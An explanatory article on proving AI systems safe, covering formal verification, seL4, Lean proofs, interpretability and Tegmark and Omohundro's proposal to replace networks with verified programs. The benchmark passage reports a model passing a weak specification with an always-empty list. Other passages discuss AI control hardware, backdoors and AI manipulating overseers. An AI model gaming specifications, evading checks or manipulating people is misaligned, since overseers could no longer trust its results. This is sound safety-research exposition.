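# Can AI systems be proved safe by understanding how they work?

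## What a proof of safety is, and why trained networks are hard to prove things about

A proof of safety for an AI system would show mathematically that the system always or never does certain things, within limits written down beforehand. Engineers already have such proofs for some ordinary software. Nobody has yet produced a comparable one for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could. Some expect proofs to become possible once people, or other AI systems, understand the computations inside these models, and they regard leaving the models unexamined as a choice. Critics answer that the models are too complicated to understand in full, that "safe" has no exact definition to prove anything against, and that a proof about a program doesn't establish what happens in the physical world.

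Most current AI systems, including language models, are neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers.

### What a guarantee contains

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, which is an exact statement, in a formal language, of what the system must or must not do. The proof guarantees that the system meets that specification in the cases it covers, provided its assumptions hold, but it doesn't guarantee that the system is safe in general.

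Specifications are easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line example in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The lines appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But they refer to natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false even though Lean accepts it as well formed. This mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds but guarantees less than its readers think.

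Five questions bring out what a particular guarantee is worth:

- Which system does it cover: the whole product or one component, the program as written or the machine code that runs?
- Which property did someone prove?
- Over which inputs does the property hold?
- How strong is the claim?
- What did the proof assume?

Safety claims about a network differ in strength. The strongest is that the network's output f(x) is acceptable under the specification for every input x in a stated set. A weaker claim is a proven upper bound ε on the share of unacceptable outputs when inputs arrive at random with known frequencies. An unproven estimate of that share is weaker still. Engineers usually get such estimates by sampling, which means running the network on randomly drawn inputs and counting the failures. Researchers can also deduce a mechanistic estimate from the weights without running any samples,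 but this too is unproven.

A proof that a system's failure rate is at most one in a million still allows a thousand failures in a billion uses, and it doesn't identify which inputs cause them. Someone who wants the system to fail will search for those inputs rather than choose inputs at random. A million random trials without a failure show, with the usual 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about three in a million, but only if real use resembles the trials.

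Assumptions matter most when the property concerns effects outside the computer. To prove that a robot arm never strikes a person, engineers need a world model, which is a formal description of the system's surroundings. Here it would cover how the arm's motors respond and how fast people move. If the description is wrong, the arm may still hit someone even though the proof is mathematically valid.

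### Finding a proof and checking it

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but checking that 89 × 97 is the answer takes a few seconds. Formal proofs are also harder to find than to check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Every step must follow from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules, so a checker can go through the steps one by one without any insight. Whoever searches for the proof has many possible next steps at each point, and the number of combinations multiplies as the proof gets longer.

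Software that does this checking is called a proof assistant, and Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. In Lean, a small component called the kernel must accept every proof. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) point out that because the checker is small and independent, the process that searches for proofs can be as complex and unreliable as one likes. A person who distrusts an AI system can therefore still rely on a proof it wrote if the checker accepts it. An older scheme called proof-carrying code similarly lets a computer run a stranger's program, because the program comes with a proof that the recipient checks.

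Until recently, people did nearly all the searching for proofs. Hales, who led the formalisation of a proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres, estimates that its roughly 500,000 lines took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

A more striking case followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had made it with Claude, the company's AI, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and volunteers confirmed that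 the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows that one checker took 3 minutes 15 seconds to check the whole exported proof on 64 processor threads, and another took just under 28 minutes on 80. Mathematicians have yet to work out and explain the new ideas in the proof, so they know that the theorem is true but not yet why. The same could happen with a theorem about an AI system.

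All this depends on the checker, and checkers have had faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a bogus AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple procedure on whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced the error to a missing check in the kernel. A separately written checker also accepted the disproof, because the version in use had an unrelated bug. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the kernel's. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that such second checkers add much, because he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed.

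Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checker itself. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude, under heavy human supervision, wrote a new checker and proved it consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent, but the compiler that builds the checker could still have bugs. Breitner, the engineer who supervised that work, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Bugs in the checker are confined to a small program that many people can test and repair. A mistaken specification is harder to catch, because no program can compare a formal statement with what its author meant.

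### A verified operating-system kernel

The best-known guarantee for working software concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel (unrelated to Lean's kernel). The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) kept their kernel very small, at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, and proved that the C code does what its specification requires.

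They used a method called refinement, which treats the specification and the code as two machines that move from state to state. A relation R pairs states of the code with states of the specification. The proof shows that if R pairs a code state s with a specification state σ, and the code can move from s to s′, then the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ that R pairs with s′. So code that starts in a paired state can never do anything the specification forbids. Klein and colleagues also concluded that the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop. The result covers every input that other programs might supply. In the formal model, those programs may change the memory they can access in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

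Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Of those 20, 11 went into work specific to seL4 and the rest into reusable tools and research. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, counted 200,000 lines of proof for the 7,500 lines of C that the proof covered, or about 27 lines for each line of code. After years of extensions, seL4's *Fact Sheet* now gives 1.3 million lines of proof. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, writes that verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, which is a strong reason to keep verified programs small.

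In 2009 the proof assumed that the compiler, the program that turns C into machine code, worked correctly. The team has since removed that assumption on some processors by using separate tools to prove that the machine code behaves as the C proof requires. The remaining assumptions, listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembler on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the good behaviour of any other device that can write directly to memory. The hardware must also match its formal model, which serves as the kernel's world model. Klein and colleagues kept that model's assumptions as weak as they could, often allowing a hardware operation to change its own part of the machine's state arbitrarily. Even so, a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory voids the guarantee. The proofs also cover only one processor core at a time, and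 the proof that secrets do not leak excludes leaks through timing.

According to seL4's own summary of its proofs, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009. Over the same years, developers found small defects in every kind of code and assumption that the proofs left out, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. This record comes from the project itself, but it is what one would expect if the guarantee is real.

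Heiser concedes that nobody can prove a specification has all the properties people expect of it, however much effort they spend, because those expectations are informal. The team partly addressed this by proving particular facts about the specification, for example that the kernel can stop one program from altering another's data without permission.

### Reading every weight and knowing why it works

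The designers of the seL4 kernel knew why it should work, which helped the people who proved it correct. People trying to prove things about a trained network don't have that help. When the kernel reuses a block of memory, no reference to the old contents may survive anywhere in the system, or a program could later follow it into the wrong data. Searching the whole system would be slow, so in some cases the kernel makes one quick local comparison instead. This is enough because the designers ensured that every object in use has at least one access token, that the tokens form a family tree, and that a token for anything inside a free block descends from the block's own token. If the block's token has no descendants, nothing inside the block is in use.

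Facts like these, which stay true throughout a program's run, are called invariants. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of them, and about 80% of the properties they had to prove were about preserving invariants. They could also divide the work, because the program consisted of functions and the proof could be split into matching parts. They had designed the kernel with the proof in mind, for instance by keeping interrupts mostly switched off while it runs.

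Training leaves no such reasons behind. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how a language model's weights, which may number in the billions or even trillions, start at random values. The model predicts the next word in a snippet of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025).

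Researchers with access to a trained network can read every weight and record the activity of every component on any prompt, yet in Quanta Magazine's words the numbers "don't add up to an explanation", and they are little use for predicting the response to a new prompt. Opacity here means that a network is open to inspection but still not understood, though philosophers have subtler accounts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to end this opacity by working out, from a network's weights and internal activity, which algorithm it runs. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

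One of their examples shows that a network can contain an algorithm that is hard to recognise. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. The network had learned to turn the numbers into angles and combine them, a method based on the Fourier transform, which the researchers understood only in retrospect. Larger networks are harder to understand because single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the obvious components are not the meaningful parts and there is no obvious way to divide a proof into smaller pieces. Quanta Magazine also reports models with many separate clusters of components that do the same job, and others in which different parts took over when researchers switched one off.

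Writing a specification is also a problem. Klein and colleagues wrote theirs in about four person-months because they could state exactly what each request to the kernel should do. Nobody knows how to write an equivalent specification for a chatbot's answers to the public.

A proof could logically do without understanding, as the Riemann proof did for a time. A network is a definite mathematical function, so one valid proof for a finite set of inputs is to run the network on each of them. But if a model takes prompts of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts to run. A usable proof has to cover vast numbers of inputs at once, so it must rely on some regularity in how the network computes, which a person or a machine has to find first.

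## The 2023 proposal to replace neural networks with verified programs

*Provably safe systems* (2023), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, is the fullest statement of the optimistic view. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Tegmark and Omohundro object that many researchers seem resigned to treating such systems as black boxes, but they agree that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. They propose letting a neural network discover algorithms and knowledge during training, then replacing it with a conventional program that has a proof attached. They therefore expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks.

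### Programs that come with proofs

Such a program is an example of proof-carrying code, an older scheme for safely running programs from untrusted sources. Necula and Lee (1996) developed it for operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. The operating system's developers publish a formal safety policy that defines what a program may do, and each program must come with a proof that it obeys the policy. Necula and Lee tested this on packet filters, small programs that pick out particular network traffic. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran without safety checks, which made them faster than filters that relied on other kinds of protection. The main practical difficulty was generating the proofs.

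Tegmark and Omohundro think AI can remove that difficulty and extend the method from packet filters to AGI. In their proposal, a neural network first learns a task. People then write the specification, with AI helping them notice requirements they have left out. Next, AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Finally, hardware checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof passes. People need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long, and they don't have to trust the AI that wrote the program and proof.

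In 2023 the hard parts were writing the program and finding the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argued that AI would get good at both, partly because it could break a proof into pieces. Suppose finding a proof means getting 100 yes-or-no choices right. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. Two separate proofs of 50 choices each have 2⁵⁰ + 2⁵⁰ combinations in total, about 2 × 10¹⁵. Reducing the search this way requires knowing where to split the proof. Good programmers often know, because they divide a program into parts and have a reason for thinking each part works. The forecast about AI has held up well. Besides its work on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

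The provably compliant hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose is further off. They list its basic theory among the open problems, along with reliable sensors and ways to detect tampering. A provably compliant chip would accept only programs with a valid proof, and the operating system could record which proofs it had checked to avoid checking them again. Similar hardware would guard nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. Chips could also be designed to stop working without a steady supply of digital tokens, which a regulator could withhold to shut them down. Every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to comply, under rules that Tegmark and Omohundro compare to drug approval.

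This makes the start of the route difficult, because training a network means running it, and nobody has a proof about a network that is still learning. *Provably Safe AI*, a review of the paper posted on the forum LessWrong, raised this problem. The reviewer thought the answer depended partly on whether the training software could prove that the network was safe. For a very capable network, that might require a proof that no information about the network could leave the training run except through the process that proves its safety.

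Tegmark and Omohundro also describe a more modest arrangement, in which an opaque network stays in use but must supply a proof of safety for each action it recommends. The guarantee would cover only the actions that pass through the checking hardware, not anything else the network does, such as persuading a person to act on its behalf.

### Coarse rules and exact ones

Several commenters on the LessWrong review thought the plan would fail at the specification. One asked for something much simpler than safety: a mathematical function that takes the colour values of a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image and gives the probability that it contains what a particular person considers a dog. The best anyone can do is train a network on pictures of dogs and use the function it computes as the definition, which makes the specification as opaque as the network it should constrain. Another commenter considered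 the rule that nobody can fly a certain plane into a building. If an AI turns that rule into a vast amount of mathematics that nobody can read, people still have to trust the AI.

Omohundro replied in the same discussion that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Some are simple to state exactly, such as the rule that a program must never read or write outside its own memory. Others would be digital versions of the rules that laboratories already follow for dangerous organisms. He agreed that choosing the rules is "not at all trivial" and thought it should be one of humanity's main activities for the next decade.

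The memory rules are the easiest to prove, but they do little about the dangers that worry Omohundro most. A program can stay within its own memory and still give someone instructions for making a weapon. The laboratory rules address these dangers more directly, but they concern organisms and people, so any proof would need a world model. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that it is worth starting with what is easy to specify, such as computer security. Better security would make an AI system harder to steal or hijack, but it wouldn't determine how the system itself behaves.

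### Compact algorithms and scattered knowledge

Replacing a network is attractive only if the replacement can be as capable. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that it can, because the power of neural networks "comes from their differentiability, not from their inscrutability". A network is differentiable, meaning that a small change to any weight causes a small change in its error, at a rate that can be calculated. If L(w) is the error of a network with weights w, each training step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where the gradient ∇L(w) lists those rates for all the weights and η is a small step size. One calculation therefore shows how to adjust billions of weights at once. Program text has no such gradient, since changing a single character often breaks a program completely. A blind search for a program of 200 characters, with 100 possible characters at each position, faces 10⁴⁰⁰ candidates.

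All this helps only with learning. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the network is one of many ways to do a lot of arithmetic in parallel. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that a conventional program could do the same job without losing performance.

A later experiment by Tegmark's group fits this division between learning and running. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks to report whether the number of ones among 16 particular bits out of 64 was odd or even. None of 40 networks trained on this task alone learned it within 2 billion examples. When the training also included four easier tasks, each using four of the 16 bits, 27 of 40 networks learned it. The networks needed broader training to learn a skill that a programmer who knows which bits matter can write in one line. The researchers stress that the task is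 fairly contrived.

The argument from differentiability is convincing for compact algorithms like this one, but much of what a language model learns isn't compact. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, and *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per weight. At those rates, a model with a trillion weights could hold 250 to 450 gigabytes. Rewriting the model as a program can't make arbitrary facts take up less room. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers to n unrelated yes-or-no questions, but fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so some sets of answers can't be produced by a program that short. A replacement that knew as much as a large language model might therefore have to be very large too.

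In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given three months after the paper, Tegmark (2023) predicted that the vast majority of a large model's weights would turn out to store facts. He proposed moving the facts into a database, leaving a small set of algorithms to prove things about. This would work for some properties. A proof that a program never writes outside its memory can hold whatever the database contains, just as the seL4 proof holds whatever other programs do. It wouldn't work for a property that depends on the facts, such as never recommending a fatal dose of a medicine, because someone would still have to check the entries on medicines and define which doses are safe.

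Some abilities don't fit well into either category. Recognising sarcasm, or a dog in a photograph, may depend on thousands of weak clues and exceptions that form neither a short algorithm nor a table of separate facts. A network can learn to use all those clues because it is differentiable, but that is no reason to think a simpler equivalent exists. A program that used every clue might run as fast as the network and be just as hard to verify.

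It can also be hard to separate a network's skills. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of odd-or-even tasks, then tried to keep the skill for one family while deleting the neurons that mattered least to it. The two skills were often entangled. After heavy deletion, a little retraining could restore the wanted skill, but it could often restore some of the unwanted one too. The degree of entanglement varied a lot between networks. Extra training with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero made the separation much cleaner in the network they examined most closely. This suggests that developers may be able to train networks to keep their skills in separate places, though networks don't reliably do so otherwise.

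### Getting the program out

Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to turn what an AI system has learned into a program. In the first, the system writes the program itself, as people do. A physicist can write down how objects fall, even though the physicist's brain is as opaque as any neural network. Their serious worry about this method is that systems may need at least human-level intelligence to convert all of their own knowledge into code, since humans are the only species that can do it fairly well. If so, the method would become reliable only after someone had built AGI, which some researchers think would be too late.

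In a second talk, also in *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) treated the same observation as grounds for hope. He said that cats can't code, while people can code a modest fraction of what they know. He conjectured that this fraction grows with intelligence, so systems close to superintelligence would be very good at exporting their knowledge. The comparison between cats and people is weak evidence for such a trend. Even if the conjecture is right, the method would work best on the systems that are most dangerous to build. The proposal also promises undiminished performance, but if a system can export only part of what it knows, the verified program will be less capable than the network, and a company under competitive pressure may prefer to deploy the network.

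This worry remains even though today's language models already write a great deal of correct code. A model can write a sorting program without examining how it sorts lists itself, because a sorted list has an exact definition and any program that meets it will do. Nobody has an equivalent definition of a good translation, so a translation program would have to capture what the network actually does.

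The other way is to give a second AI full access to the first one's trained network and have it work out the algorithms the network learned. Tegmark and Omohundro call this artificial neuroscience, and it amounts to automated mechanistic interpretability. The first network doesn't need to describe itself, so the method might work on systems well below human level. Full access also gives the method an advantage over the study of brains. Researchers have made the method work on small networks that learned compact algorithms, such as binary addition.

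Whichever method produces the program, the proof shows that the program meets the specification, not that it matches the original network. The proof can therefore succeed even if the conversion loses some of the network's knowledge, unless the specification requires that knowledge.

### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a system without a safety proof leaves an opening for an attacker. They rely on Kurt Gödel's 1929 completeness theorem for first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about objects and how they are related. The theorem implies that if a statement cannot be proved from a set of axioms, some mathematical structure satisfies the axioms but makes the statement false. They reason that, because even the largest computers have a finite number of states, a safety property that has no proof must have some way to fail,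 and that a sufficiently powerful AGI may find it.

A device with 300 bits of state has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Let T give its starting state and the exact rule by which each input moves it from one state to the next, and let φ be the statement that the device never enters a forbidden state. If no sequence of inputs leads to a forbidden state, a proof of φ exists, because one could in principle list every state the device can reach and confirm that none is forbidden. The argument is therefore correct for this device. If there is no proof of φ, some sequence of inputs leads to a forbidden state.

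The argument depends on the description being finite and complete. In arithmetic, a statement can be true of the ordinary whole numbers and still have no proof, because the usual axioms also fit other number systems in which the statement is false. That is why the completeness theorem doesn't conflict with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The full description of the 300-bit device, by contrast, fits only that device, apart from changes of label. But a description that leaves out part of the device's surroundings fits many situations, so a property may have no proof merely because it fails in a situation that never occurs.

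Even for the 300-bit device, the theorem doesn't show that anyone could find the proof or write it down. A computer that checked a billion billion states a second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to check them all. A far shorter proof may exist. For example, a few lines are enough if every forbidden state has a 1 as its first bit, and that bit starts at 0 and no rule changes it. But a short proof needs some regularity like this, which a device may not have. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that the safety of a single fixed, finite system is decidable, meaning that some procedure always gives the right answer. In the worst case, however, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody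 knows a method for such problems that stays practical as the systems grow.

Engineers who fail to find a proof can't conclude that their system is unsafe. There may be no proof, the shortest one may be too long to write down, or the search may have missed it. The LessWrong review added that people may have asked for a stricter property than safety requires, in which case they can infer little about the danger from the lack of a proof.

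An attacker may be unable to find a way to break a rule even when one exists. A lock with a 128-bit secret key has an input that opens it, so nobody can prove that no input will, but someone who doesn't know the key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities to try. Cryptographers usually prove only that breaking a system would require solving a problem they believe is too hard. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend cryptography as a model for safety proofs, and the hardware they propose would check digital signatures. Some of their guarantees would therefore depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, and would fall short of Tegmark's 2023 aim of making harm impossible under the laws of physics.

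The theorem also applies only to the device as described. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone hides a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, on a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. A description of the chip as 300 bits doesn't include the capacitor, so a proof based on that description would remain valid while the attacker took control. They propose secure manufacturing and hardware that is easier to inspect. They also list as an open problem how to measure and limit the error from treating a physical object as a computation.

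### The "only path" claim

The paper's subtitle is "the only path to controllable AGI". In the text, Tegmark and Omohundro argue more cautiously that provable safety is, or may be, the only path that guarantees control. They reason that a superintelligent adversary could manipulate people's beliefs and the evidence they rely on, but could not prove a falsehood. Tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't establish that there is none. Training a model to avoid harmful behaviour may only make that behaviour rarer, so that the right prompt can still bring it out. Tegmark and Omohundro say that supporters of other approaches should explain in detail how those approaches guarantee success.

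If AI safety requires a guarantee, then some form of proof is almost by definition the only way to achieve it. That doesn't show that the necessary proofs are achievable, or that methods without guarantees will fail. The paper's own comparison with drug approval suggests that weaker evidence can be enough, because regulators approve drugs on statistical evidence from trials. Three months later, Tegmark used the same comparison to ask for somewhat less. He wanted AGI to be illegal without provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least", much as drug makers must report how often side effects occur. The paper's list of open problems already included proving that the probability of a bad outcome is below some limit.

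The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, whose main targets include the paper's claims, urges extreme scepticism that verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. The LessWrong review was more hopeful, giving the strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing the risk from AI if the world coordinated to require it, but said it was hard to see how such coordination would come about.

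## Turning trained networks into code, and AI that writes verified code

Five months after Tegmark and Omohundro proposed extracting programs from trained networks, Tegmark's group tried it on very small ones. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding two binary numbers or reporting the largest number so far in a list. Their software then turned the networks for 32 of the 62 tasks into Python programs without human help.

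### From hidden states to formulas

The networks were recurrent, meaning that they read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers (the hidden state) from each step to the next. If xᵢ is the i-th input, the hidden state hᵢ and the output yᵢ follow

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ),

where training sets the weights inside f and g. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest network that got every example right in a test batch of 65,536. They dropped any task that no network learned perfectly, so a failure on one of the 62 is a failure of extraction, not of learning.

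A trained network's weights usually look random, partly because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. For example, mixing the numbers in the hidden state together and undoing the mixing wherever the network uses them doesn't change any output. The software looks for a mixture that makes the weights simple, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Without this step, the program for adding the last five numbers was full of constants such as 190 and 480, but with it the program stored the last five inputs and added them up.

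Next, the software replaces the hidden state with bits or whole numbers. A hidden state could take any value, but 10,000 hidden states from the binary addition network fell into four tight clusters, as one would expect if the network was storing two bits. There are 24 ways to label the four clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the software keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. In tasks with whole numbers, the hidden states often form a stretched and shifted grid instead. Suppose they lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so each hidden state h equals 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5, and the software can work with k.

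The functions f and g are now look-up tables, and the software searches for the shortest formula that reproduces each one. For bits, it can always write a formula that lists the cases that give a 1, and it then looks for a shorter one. For whole numbers, it tries a linear formula first, then every expression of up to six symbols built from operations such as addition, remainder and absolute value.

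### Binary addition, step by step

The program from the binary addition network reads both numbers from the right, one place at a time. It keeps two bits, a and b. At each place it looks at b and the two input bits, c and d. It sets a to 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1, and outputs a. It then sets b to 1 if at least two of the three are 1. So b is the carry, and the network had learned the method that children learn for adding on paper. Adding 6 (0110) and 3 (0011) goes like this:

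| Place | Bit of 6 | Bit of 3 | Carry in | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2s | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1001, which is 9.

Michaud and colleagues then translated this program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover. They added an invariant specifying what b must equal after each step, and Dafny confirmed that the program adds every pair of 10-bit numbers correctly, ignoring any carry out of the top place. There are only about a million such pairs, so a computer could have checked each one, and the proof matters more as an illustration of the 2023 proposal. The invariant was easy to write because b had a recognisable meaning, which nobody could have seen in the raw weights. The guarantee covers only the Dafny program, not the network it came from.

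### Why the other tasks failed

In some networks the hidden states lay close to a grid but not exactly on it, so a few entries in the look-up table were wrong. A person can often still guess the formula from such a table, but the software needs a formula that fits every entry. Other networks, such as those that find the most common number in a list, stored information in continuous quantities instead of discrete states.

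More than half of the successes involved only copying, adding or subtracting numbers, and none needed a hidden state of more than seven numbers. But the software couldn't extract a program from one network that had learned to track the smallest input so far, even though its hidden state was a single number.

Large language models pass thousands of continuously varying numbers from layer to layer, and there is little reason to expect them to fall into a few clusters. Michaud and colleagues call their work a "modest first attempt" and leave larger networks, and the transformer design that most language models use, to future research. They also gave GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, examples from each task and asked it to write the program directly. It solved 30 tasks but missed 13 of the 32 that their method had solved. Language models have since become much better at programming,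 and most later work has used them to write code directly.

### Vericoding

In vericoding, an AI writes a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets a given specification. In November 2025, Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote.

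The researchers collected 12,504 specifications. They took some from existing collections of verified programs and deleted the code and proofs. Others began as programming puzzles or documentation for NumPy, a widely used numerical library, and language models translated many of these into formal specifications. Most tasks ask for a single function, and a solution usually takes fewer than 100 lines. A model normally had five attempts at each task and received the error messages after each failure. The software also rejected known tricks, such as telling the checker to assume something false, which makes any claim provable.

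The headline rates count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model solved 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Rust and 17.9% in Lean. The languages differ partly because Dafny and Verus, the tool used for Rust, pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to write more of it. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models' training data included a lot of mathematics in Lean but little program verification.

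Tegmark also said that the success rate on an easier task, proving that existing Dafny code meets its specification, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. But the 68% was for one model and the 96% was for several combined. The best single model reached 89%, still a large improvement.

The benchmark also shows that a program can be proved to meet its specification without doing what was intended. One task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification required the result to be in order and to contain a number x exactly when x is in the input and appears once in the result. A model wrote a program that always returns an empty list, and proved that it met the specification. No number is in an empty list, so both sides of the condition are always false and the condition holds. The specification should have required that x be in the result exactly when it is in the input, and separately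 that nothing appear twice. Running the program on a single example would have exposed the mistake. The researchers inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

### From single functions to whole projects

Real software consists of many functions that depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 projects adapted from real software, with a total of 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. An agent had 90 minutes to write the code for a project and prove every specification in Lean. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects.

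The remaining specifications in a project tended to depend on the same few invariants, which the agent hadn't found. In the projects that agents completed, helper theorems typically made up more than 70% of the proof text, and nearly all of these projects used at least one helper for several specifications. This resembles the seL4 proof, most of which concerned invariants. The time limit probably held some agents back, since those using Claude models were still writing proofs when it expired.

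One finding supports Tegmark and Omohundro's preference for writing new code over verifying existing code. In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one of its own, and proved all 250 specifications. When the same agents had to work with the original code, they proved 201. But the simpler programs were less efficient, which counts against the promise that verified replacements needn't lose performance.

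Ye and colleagues also let agents prove that a specification was impossible to meet, which revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs can't reveal a specification that is possible to meet but wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports defects of that kind from a project in which AI agents wrote and verified security software. They include an encoder that worked for only one of the settings it was supposed to support, and a faulty routine for deriving keys that passed every proof. Such defects were found by methods weaker than proof: running known test cases, exchanging data with other implementations, and having people reread the specifications.

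AI has also made verification much faster. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that verifying a safety checker for the programming language Move took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without it.

### Verifying Signal

In April 2026, Signal, Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation, where Tegmark works on verification, announced the most ambitious of these projects, a joint effort to verify Signal's protocol and the Rust code that implements it. Signal is an encrypted messaging service that protects the communications of more than 100 million people, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*.

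Tegmark (2026) sets out the stages of verifying Signal in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*. One group of researchers models an attacker and proves that the protocols resist it. Another translates Signal's Rust functions into Lean and proves that each function does its job. Later stages connect the two sets of proofs, then cover how the app manages sessions and how the protocols work together.

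A typical function does arithmetic on numbers too large for a computer to handle whole, so it stores each as five 64-bit numbers. Programmers have optimised the code for speed, which makes it hard to see whether it is right. Its specification is much simpler: the output must equal the input modulo a fixed prime number, and each of the five parts must stay below a stated limit. Cryptography suits verification because mathematics often defines the right answer exactly. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes Microsoft's similar use of Lean for new cryptographic code in the library behind Windows and the Azure cloud service.

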